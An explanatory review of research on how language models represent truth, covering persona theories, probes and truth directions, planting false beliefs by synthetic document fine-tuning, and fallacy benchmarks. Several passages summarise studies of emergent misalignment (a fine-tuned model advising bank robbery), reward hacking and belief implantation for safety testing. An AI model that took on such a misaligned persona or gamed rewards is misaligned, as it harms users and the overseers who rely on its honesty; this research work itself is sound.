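In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this explanation. Other researchers had recently found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, contain information about whether a statement is true. It was unclear how a model could learn this by predicting text that mixes truth and falsehood. Joshi and colleagues suggested that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on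 certain facts. A model can group these authors into a persona, infer from a prompt whether such an author is writing, and continue the text accordingly. The persona would also connect topics, so a model could expect both a health agency and a physics journal to be right.

If this is correct, a model should form an expectation about truthfulness before it answers. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open model trained to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65 per cent, which was better than random guessing. (F1 combines how often a classifier's positive predictions are right with how many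 of the positive cases it finds.) Giving the probe the answer as well raised the score only slightly.

Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, so it may not have detected anything like an author. The question "Why must the air above a wing catch up with the air below?" contains a false assumption, and a model could learn that such questions usually get bad answers.

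Their other test used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other 20 per cent. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not help with a question about climate. They also trained one copy on untruthful answers and two more on ordinary question-and-answer sets of the same size. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

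| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | A separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (general questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on ordinary questions did not help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. A fifth of the data worked as well as four-fifths, which suggests that the training brought out a tendency Alpaca already had. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On the separate set, the rise from 54 to 59 per cent is within the margin of error but the fall to 31 per cent is not, so there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness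 spreads beyond TruthfulQA than that truthfulness does.

### Later fine-tuning experiments

Later experiments showed that bad behaviour can spread much further. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers' explanation, which resembles that of Joshi and colleagues, is that pretraining leaves a model with many personas, and strengthening a bad one is an easy way to make the wrong advice more probable but also strengthens that persona's other behaviour.

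The same experiments suggest that a bad character and a tendency to state falsehoods are separate. The researchers used steering, adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its answers change. The direction most closely tied to the broad change, which they call the "toxic persona", produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. A direction associated with sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A model may therefore predict a false statement for several reasons, including that the author is joking.

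This spread is fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice with many training settings. On a suitable scale, the rate of unsafe advice about home repairs followed the rate of unsafe medical advice along nearly the same line for all five models. Loss of truthfulness is less uniform. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on 12 models fine-tuned narrowly on code or medical data. Six became less truthful on TruthfulQA after both kinds of training, four after neither, and two after only one.

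It is also uncertain how much these experiments reveal about pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to such personas did not reliably cause the broad change, while fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Pretraining text consists largely of documents, so a result that depends on the question-and-answer format may not describe how personas first form.

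### An arithmetic world with truthful speakers

To control the pretraining text, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial data. Each line of text named a speaker and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Here "op" stood for one of several made-up operators, each with a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful speaker would usually write 5 and an untruthful speaker 1.

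In one version, two speakers used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20 per cent. In the second version, each speaker was right about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful speakers. Probes for whether the model's next answer would be truthful worked better in the first version and gave erratic results in the second.

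The truthful group also affected what models predicted in new cases. Some speakers appeared in training with only three of the four operators, and the models then had to predict their answers on the fourth. When the training data included a truthful group, the model predicted the true answer for a speaker who had been right about the other three operators. Without that group, it predicted the false answer for the most truthful new speaker, because the most similar speaker in training had been wrong about that operator.

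Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a model computes only the answer it gives. They trained one probe to read off the true answer and another the false one. Whichever speaker the line named, the probe for the true answer was right 92 to 100 per cent of the time, and the probe for the false answer 79 to 96 per cent. Control probes for an unrelated answer scored below 50 per cent. The small model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that suited the speaker. If large models do the same, a model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one.

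A sceptic can accept all of this, because the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. If they had swapped the labels, the training text would have been much the same, with two groups of speakers who each agree among themselves. The model learned which group a speaker belonged to, but it could not have learned from its data which group was right.

### What it is worth to infer the truth

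In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues removed speakers and style. They proposed the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements are more likely to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. They also worked out how much a model gains by exploiting this pattern.

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. If the attribute is the capital, a text might be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". A hidden variable T determines whether the text is truthful. With probability ρ, the text is truthful and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from A possible attributes, as in "France, Lima, Japan, Oslo". The model is not given T, but if it has memorised the capital of France, it can infer T from the second token, which helps it predict the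 fourth.

Suppose that A is large. A model that ignores T should give the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the wrong ones. Its average penalty for the last token is then

ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) [log(1/(1 − ρ)) + log A]

A model that knows T pays nothing on truthful texts, because it is certain of the answer. On untruthful ones it can only guess among A attributes, so its average penalty is (1 − ρ) log A. The difference between the two penalties is the gain from knowing T:

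H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits:

- For ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.
- For ρ = 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.
- For ρ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits.

A gain of 1 bit means the model gives the real last token twice as much probability on average (a geometric average), and a gain of 0.08 bits means about 6 per cent more. Tracking truth therefore improves prediction most when true and false texts are equally common. It helps little when nearly all the texts are true, but the gain is zero only if all are true or all are false.

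### First memorise, then sort

A model must learn that the capital of France is Paris before it can detect that "France, Lima" is wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small models learn in this order. They trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ at 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the attributes and confidently predicted the correct one, even at the end of false texts. A probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the text had begun with a false one.

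The second phase came later when false texts were rarer. It still came when only one text in a thousand was false, but not when every text was true. In a simplified version of the model, where the attention to earlier tokens was fixed, the separation appeared even when every text was true. If the first pair is always correct, attending to it does not improve predictions, so a model that learns where to attend never compares the stated attribute with the one it has stored.

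The simplified version also shows how a network can make this comparison. When the network processes "France", it adds a component for the expected answer, Paris, to its internal vector (a list of numbers). When it reaches the attribute in the text, it subtracts that attribute's component. If the text gives Paris, the two components largely cancel. If it gives Lima, the added Paris component and the subtracted Lima component both remain, so the vector is longer.

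A standard step called normalisation then divides every vector by its own length, so that all vectors have the same length. If the vector has length 1.4 after a true pair and 2.4 after a false one, a component that had size 1 in both cases now has size 0.71 after the true pair and 0.42 after the false one. A threshold between these values separates true from false, so the component acts as a linear direction for truth. Rescaling also makes the stored answer to the next question stand out more after a true pair, which raises the model's confidence in that answer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the position of the first attribute, the simplified model has no linear separator for truth without normalisation but generally has one with it.

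More ordinary networks showed a similar sequence when trained on short English sentences about things such as where people worked. The sentences came in pairs that were either both true or both false. Networks with up to nine layers first memorised the facts, then developed activations that separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly.

### Do false statements cluster in real text?

All these experiments build in the assumption that falsehoods appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues cite evidence for this in real text, from a collection of documents whose events are labelled, for example, as "certain-true" or "certain-false". About 2.1 per cent of the events they counted were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false in about 0.04 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, roughly twice as high.

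This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels do not record whether a statement is false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) created them for *MAVEN-FACT* by asking annotators to judge from the text alone whether each event had happened. If an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labelled certain-false although the sentence is true. The figures therefore show only that events that did not happen tend to appear in the same documents. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that they come from Wikipedia, where pages full of falsehoods are probably rare.

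The hypothesis is still plausible, since some sources, such as fact-checked reference works, are more reliable than others, such as conspiracy sites. There is also practical evidence that knowing the kind of text helps prediction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a recent Chinese model trained with a label before each pretraining text, giving its type, language, subject and source, to make the following tokens easier to predict. However, a label like "book" or "web" is a weak guide to whether a text is true. Nobody has measured how strongly false claims cluster in a full pretraining corpus, so the size of the incentive in practice is unknown.

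### Tests on pretrained models

If large models have learned that falsehoods tend to occur together, they should assign a higher probability to a false sentence after seeing a few others. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model along its truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

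They also examined copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved during pretraining. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and those before the last, the context, were either all true or all false. The table's third column gives the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the final word after a false context than after a true one.

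| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe for a true context | Extra uncertainty after a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth signal grew together, without the long gap seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. They found no evidence that normalisation produced the signal in Pythia, where it built up gradually across many layers. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise from prediction, but large models may develop theirs differently.

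Other evidence fits the idea that memorised facts come first. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a single truth direction in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On common facts that the model could reproduce, the direction ranked true above false 94 per cent of the time. On a harder set, where the model could complete only about a third of the facts tested, the figure was 79 per cent. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this is only mild support.

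Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both general directions and ones that work only in particular domains. The idea of one truth direction for every subject is therefore too simple.

A model's ability to work out who is speaking can also fluctuate during training. Wen and colleagues gave copies of OLMo 3 saved during training about a hundred unremarkable facts about a famous person, as questions and answers. From fairly early in training, the largest model could name one such person about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who that person's doctor was, swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one saved copy to the next. Recognising a persona evidently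 doesn't guarantee that a model will use everything it has learned about that persona.

### "True" means most common

As Ravfogel and colleagues state, the true attribute of a subject in the four-token texts is the one that appears most often with it. If most texts gave Lyon as the capital of France and the rest gave various other cities, the same training would produce a direction that marked Lyon as true and Paris as false.

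Their false answers are also random, while many real misconceptions are consistent. Suppose instead that every untruthful text gives the same wrong capital for each country. A model that doesn't use T must split its prediction between two answers, with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ, and its average penalty is H(ρ). A model that uses T has no penalty. The gain from using T is the same as before, but T now only distinguishes two consistent sets of answers. As with Krestnikov's coherent errors, an even mix of the two gives no reason to favour either.

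The second premise of the sceptical argument is therefore too strong. Predicting documents that contain several related claims rewards a model for checking each claim against what it has learned elsewhere, which is a kind of judgment. But this judgment is about agreement with other text, so it may be wrong about a popular misconception.

### Continuing a false text

Training rewards a model for tracking truth when that improves its predictions, but the best prediction of what comes next in a false text is often another falsehood. Llama's behaviour after two false sentences is what this training should produce. It also fits the rival hypothesis that a model can give a fallacious argument that it is able to reject.

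The internal signal can change along with the answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a direction for factual answers in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They included prompts that told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, to stop the direction from just tracking whichever answer the prompt called for. They then gave Gemma a pre-written conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, and the direction now marked the false answers as factual. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

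In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The signal for questions on that topic swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. It hardly moved after an openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the signal adapts to the role a model is playing, and they doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changes. Larger versions of Gemma shifted more than smaller ones.

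These results make it harder to say what a model "really" judges to be true. Steering Llama towards truth still helped after false sentences, as if the model had kept track of the right answer while expecting a wrong one. In Gemma, the signal that should have flagged the false answer had reversed. A sceptic can point out that the context controlled the signal, though a defender of the rival hypothesis can reply that it had almost no effect on general science.

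### Two ways of asking about a wing

A question about lift can read like a school textbook, with a heading such as "Bernoulli's principle in everyday life", or like an engineering paper, with mentions of circulation and angle of attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of school texts on lift give the fallacious equal-transit-time explanation and 5 per cent of engineering papers do. If the textbook wording makes a school author 90 per cent likely and an engineer 10 per cent likely, the best prediction gives the fallacy a probability of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 63.5 per cent. If the engineering wording reverses those odds, the probability is 11.5 per cent. The same model should then give the fallacy in answer to the textbook-style question and the correct explanation in answer to the engineering-style one, although it could give either explanation in both cases.

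A general expectation of truth would not necessarily help the pupil. School textbooks are right about most things, so a page that correctly explains magnets and gravity should make a model expect a textbook explanation of lift, which is often the fallacious one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that truthful authors do not agree on every fact. The engineering wording helps because it points to a narrower group of authors who are right about lift.

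Wording would also change the answer if the sceptical argument were right, so comparing the two prompts would not settle whether the model has classed the fallacy as false. It would be better to ask a neutrally worded question about lift after a few obvious falsehoods on other subjects, and again after a few obvious truths. The falsehoods should make the model more likely to give the equal-transit-time explanation if it has classed that explanation as false, and less likely if it has classed it as true because so many texts repeat it.

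## Training on refutations and on planted falsehoods

A page that debunks the equal-transit-time explanation of lift has to state it, so a model trained on that page is trained to predict the false claim as well as the verdict that it is false. Retaining both together would help the model answer a pupil's question, but it might instead retain only the claim or a loose association between wings and myths, neither of which would help.

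In principle, the order of the words matters. Suppose a page says that the air must meet again at the trailing edge, then adds that this is a myth. If X is the claim and F the verdict, the model's penalty on the page is

−log p(X) − log p(F | X)

A textbook that endorsed the claim would produce the same first term, so training on either the textbook or the refutation makes the model more likely to state the claim without a warning before it. If the refutation instead opens with "It is a myth that", the penalty becomes −log p(F) − log p(X | F), where F is that opening and X is the claim. An ideal predictor would then make the claim more likely only after a warning. Real networks store what they learn in shared parameters, so the claim could also become more likely without one.

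### Learning to discount a source

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns less from a source that has been wrong before. They gave famous people random aliases, then fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, used as tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. In a second round, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions.

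The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag, even though all the new definitions were correct and nothing in the second round rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it grew with model size. On a more direct test, in which the model had to give the name behind an alias, it did even better with definitions that had a third tag it had never seen, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models discount a source with a bad record than that they give extra weight to one with a good record.

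A source that is usually right can also mislead a model. When the tags were right about 95 per cent of the people in the first round, the model relied more on the tag than on the answers it had seen about a particular person. School textbooks could mislead a model about lift in the same way.

The model did not necessarily retain a definition's tag. When the definition followed the standard order of tag, alias and person, a probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations while the model answered a question about the alias. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag. This makes sense if a model learns to predict the tag only from the words before it. By analogy, "The equal-transit-time theory is a myth" might teach a model to associate the verdict with the theory more strongly than "Myth: the air must meet again" would, but random tags are very different from prose.

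In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first round. When they asked directly about the link between aliases and people, the model linked them more strongly after "is" than after "is not". "Is" had no such advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived.

### Planted claims that carry a warning

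Later experiments used whole documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, usually one claim at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on them. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, is useful in safety research, where a tester may want a model to hold a particular false belief.

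They then tried adding warnings at the top of every document. One warning said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer one listed which parts were false, and another announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The models recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Even so, the warnings weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The models believed more plausible claims almost as much as they did without a warning.

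An instruction to pretend worked better. The researchers trained the model on chats that each opened by telling it that the claim was false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suspect that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document reduced the model's belief in the claims but did not prevent it for every kind of claim.

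The wording of a denial may matter too. Gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, described fine-tuning tests inspired by a paper on "negation neglect". Simply stating that the document was false had little effect on belief in it. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert call it false, reduced belief significantly, even though the denials were roughly equal in length. These are one person's unfinished experiments, so they are only weak evidence.

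The reputation of the people making a claim mattered much less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and belief in the claims hardly changed. Li and colleagues did find a preference for newspaper style, but their training set contained two competing versions of each fact, whereas the sources in the planted documents all agreed.

In the wing example, these results suggest that putting a brief label such as "common misconception" above a confident retelling of the fallacy may do little good. They are weaker evidence about proper refutations, because the planted documents still supported the claim after the warning, whereas an article like Babinsky's gives reasons to reject it and describes smoke whose movement contradicts it. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on falsehoods with both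 negative labels and paired corrections. If labels have as little effect as they did in Llama, any benefit would have to come mostly from the corrections.

### How deeply a planted claim takes hold

A model that repeats a planted claim may have learned only a form of words. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured three things, which they call belief depth:

- **Use in related questions.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, for example, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
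- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Similarity to true facts inside the model.** They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the planted claims.

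The planted claims usually passed the first two tests. An ordinary truth probe also tended to classify them as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and searched for any direction that separated the false claims from genuine facts. The results depended on how plausible the claim had been to start with.

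| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Could not detect it |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three claims out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected it |
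| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected it |

The first row is the least informative, because the unmodified model also often preferred the false version of these events. A successful strict probe does not prove disbelief, because the planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

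Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief by translating activations from the middle layers of a model with 8 billion parameters into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model processed an answer. After training on 10,000 documents about one false claim, these words were about as rare for that claim as for true statements, but they still came up for other false claims. As a side effect, the model became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

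A model that had only seen the wing fallacy taught as correct might therefore repeat it as settled fact, with no internal sign of error. The fallacy would also be fairly easy to plant. Slocum and colleagues found that claims were easier to implant if the original model already assigned them a higher probability, and pretraining text contains plenty of support for the equal-time premise. The more plausible claims typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. How this compares with pretraining is unclear, since the text on wings there is often contradictory and is scattered among trillions of other tokens.

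### Repeating a claim without reasoning from it

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested models' direct answers separately from decisions that depend on them. They trained eight models on false capitals, with 1,000 statements for each, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. They then used the models in a game where a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and chose the city that best fitted the answers.

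Training on false capitals made the program choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than training on true ones did. After the false training, Llama 3.1 favoured the false capital in 99.4 per cent of direct tests, but the program chose it in only 2.8 per cent of games, compared with 1.1 per cent after truthful training. Part of the gap between tests and games arises because the program can correct one inconsistent answer per game. But the gap was already present in the smallest model's answers, which favoured the false side on only 42.4 per cent of the individual questions that separated the two capitals.

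After 500 statements per capital, a model with 1.5 billion parameters also sometimes chose the false capital in games while still preferring the true one on direct tests. This happened in 12 of the 18 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Later training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions. A model that correctly calls the equal-time premise a myth could therefore still give wrong answers about air speeds.

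Varied training text seems to help a model use a claim in its reasoning. When Slocum and colleagues increased the variety of the documents but not their number, answers to direct questions changed little, but the model used the claim much more in indirect reasoning. Tian and Rizoiu built their false statements from templates, which may be why their models recited the capitals without using them, although the models and tests also differed. The wing fallacy often appears as much the same short paragraph, so a model might recite it and still predict correctly that smoke above the wing arrives first. Inconsistent answers would then come from a memorised passage alongside a better understanding of airflow, and would not show that the model has no judgment at all.

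Even training on a varied set of documents can fail to change a model's behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they did not. However, this belief was about what is acceptable, and the result may not hold for beliefs about facts.

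Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages from the false posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings, with counts ranging from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three runs. It mentioned them in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The model often repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated number, and training on the misleading wording produced the story even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24.

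A correction to the wing fallacy might likewise remove one detail and leave the rest of the false explanation. ChatGPT's 2023 answer included the claims that the air takes a longer path and moves faster, but omitted the claim about equal times. Nobody knows whether a correction caused this, but a test that checked only for the phrase "same time" would have missed the error.

### Finding the fault

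A model can reason from a false claim and still say what is wrong with it. The Llama model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief varies with context in this way depends more on its subject than on its origin. If so, beliefs from ordinary pretraining could vary just as much.

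With more plausible claims, the models usually failed to find the fault even when Slocum and colleagues told them to look for one. In debates, they often defended the claim with details from the planted documents. More reasoning did not help much. When Qwen3, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, wrote up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it said that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. Across several families of models, the larger ones held planted beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers suggest that their reasoning training had given them little reason to question what they took to be facts.

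The equal-time premise is more like the claim about Roman concrete than the one about inverse cube gravity, because it sounds technical and contradicts nothing that most people know. A model trained only on the lesson might therefore miss the error. A model also trained on pages that debunk the fallacy could learn to repeat their criticism and still miss the same mistake in an unfamiliar argument.

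None of these experiments mixed lessons with reasoned rebuttals of the same claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer by continuing pretraining on true and false versions of the same facts, with the false share varied from 10 to 100 per cent. However, a page that gives the right answer differs from one that explains why the popular answer is wrong, and it is not known how many such explanations would offset a given number of lessons.

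## Naming fallacies on request

A simple way to test whether a model can recognise a bad argument is to show it one and ask. Researchers have built many such tests, mostly from short everyday arguments with informal fallacies. The scores are hard to interpret because people often disagree about the right answer, and because a model may recognise a familiar kind of argument without judging whether it is good.

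### Three forms of the task

Detection is the task of deciding whether a text contains a fallacy. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), which describes a competition between research teams, gives the example of a comment about Honda cars. The writer dismisses the whole brand because a friend's Honda died at 80,000 miles and the transmission in the writer's own Honda failed twice. The correct answer is that the comment contains a fallacy.

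In fallacy classification, a model is given a fallacious argument and has to name the fallacy. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) reprints an example from LOGIC, a dataset with 13 labels. Someone passes their exams every time they wear a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace is the cause. The label that fits is "false cause".

Localisation means finding where the fallacy lies. In an example from *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), the title of a forum post is a question about whether a law degree can lead to a job in finance. The writer of the text below it calls this typical law school arrogance and asks why not become a brain surgeon. A model has to mark the shortest run of sentences that contains the argument and label it an appeal to ridicule. It can leave out the title, because the word "this" already refers to it.

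Most good everyday arguments are not valid in the strict sense. A climatologist's statement that the sea is warming is a good reason to believe it, but the climatologist could be wrong. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition would make the argument from the climatologist's statement a fallacy too. In practice, annotators judge whether the premises reasonably support the conclusion. "Acceptable" is a better word for arguments that pass this looser test, although datasets usually label them "valid" or "none".

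The LOGIC dataset, from 2022, contains 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz and study websites. All of them are fallacious, so it can test classification but not detection. Helwe and colleagues built MAFALDA by merging earlier collections and annotating 200 texts by hand, in which they found 260 fallacies. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 people to write comments on news articles, usually with a specified fallacy and with suggestions from GPT-4. They wrote 7,706 comments, 3,130 of which were meant to be free of fallacies. Small models trained on these comments reached F1 scores of 0.86 for detection and 0.87 for classification.

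Hong and colleagues (2024) covered far more kinds of fallacy: 232. Helwe and colleagues object that nobody can keep so many in mind while annotating, and that the examples were toy sentences generated by GPT-4. According to Papadopulos and colleagues, Hong's team found that models had more trouble with fallacies of form than of content, and that giving them definitions barely helped. Later researchers have mostly used shorter lists of labels. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tests detection and classification separately, and Papadopulos and colleagues cite it as showing that reasoning models classify fallacies better than other models.

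### How far people agree

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people sort arguments into two equally common classes and agree on 84 per cent of them, they would have agreed on 50 per cent by chance, so κ is 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

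Yeh and colleagues hired two experts with doctorates in linguistics to label 237 comments from their dataset, CoCoLoFa. The experts' average κ was 0.47 with each other, and 0.57 and 0.46 with the dataset's labels. On comments from Reddit, their agreement with each other fell to 0.38. For hasty generalisation, it was 0.21 on CoCoLoFa and slightly below zero on Reddit. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment contained any fallacy at all, which is the question that matters most for judging arguments.

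Readers sometimes disagree because they know different things. Helwe and colleagues cite a warning to use disinfectant or catch Covid-19. One reader may find this plausible, but another who believes the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces may see an appeal to fear. Readers also fill in unstated premises differently, and some arguments fit two labels. *ArgBench* (2026) gave one model the argument that either objective right and wrong exist or torturing babies for fun could be right. The model focused on the two extreme options. The benchmark counts this as an error because the model overlooked the emotional language, but many people would accept either answer.

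Dataset builders often settle disputes over labels by discussion or a vote, which makes the labels look more certain than they are. Helwe and colleagues instead accept any of several defensible labels for the same passage. In *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, a competition on Italian social media posts, Ramponi and Tonelli (2026) likewise keep both experts' labels where the two genuinely disagree.

### Scores of recent models

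Papadopulos and colleagues tested six models on LOGIC. When the prompt gave only the names of the dataset's 13 classes, the models chose the official label 56 to 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 61.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o. The researchers then had o4-mini extract typical patterns from the training examples, such as "because many people believe X, X must be true". When the prompt also included these patterns, similar examples and explanations, o4-mini's score rose to 74.2 per cent.

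Many of the remaining errors were near misses. In one item, a doctor defends a treatment because the department has used it for years with good results. The official label is "irrelevant authority", but o4-mini's first choice was an appeal to popularity. When the researchers let it name five patterns, its first choice was right for 66.7 per cent of items, and one of the five was right for 88.5 per cent. Circular reasoning was the easiest class. When asked to match patterns, GPT-4.1-mini missed every case of equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through the argument.

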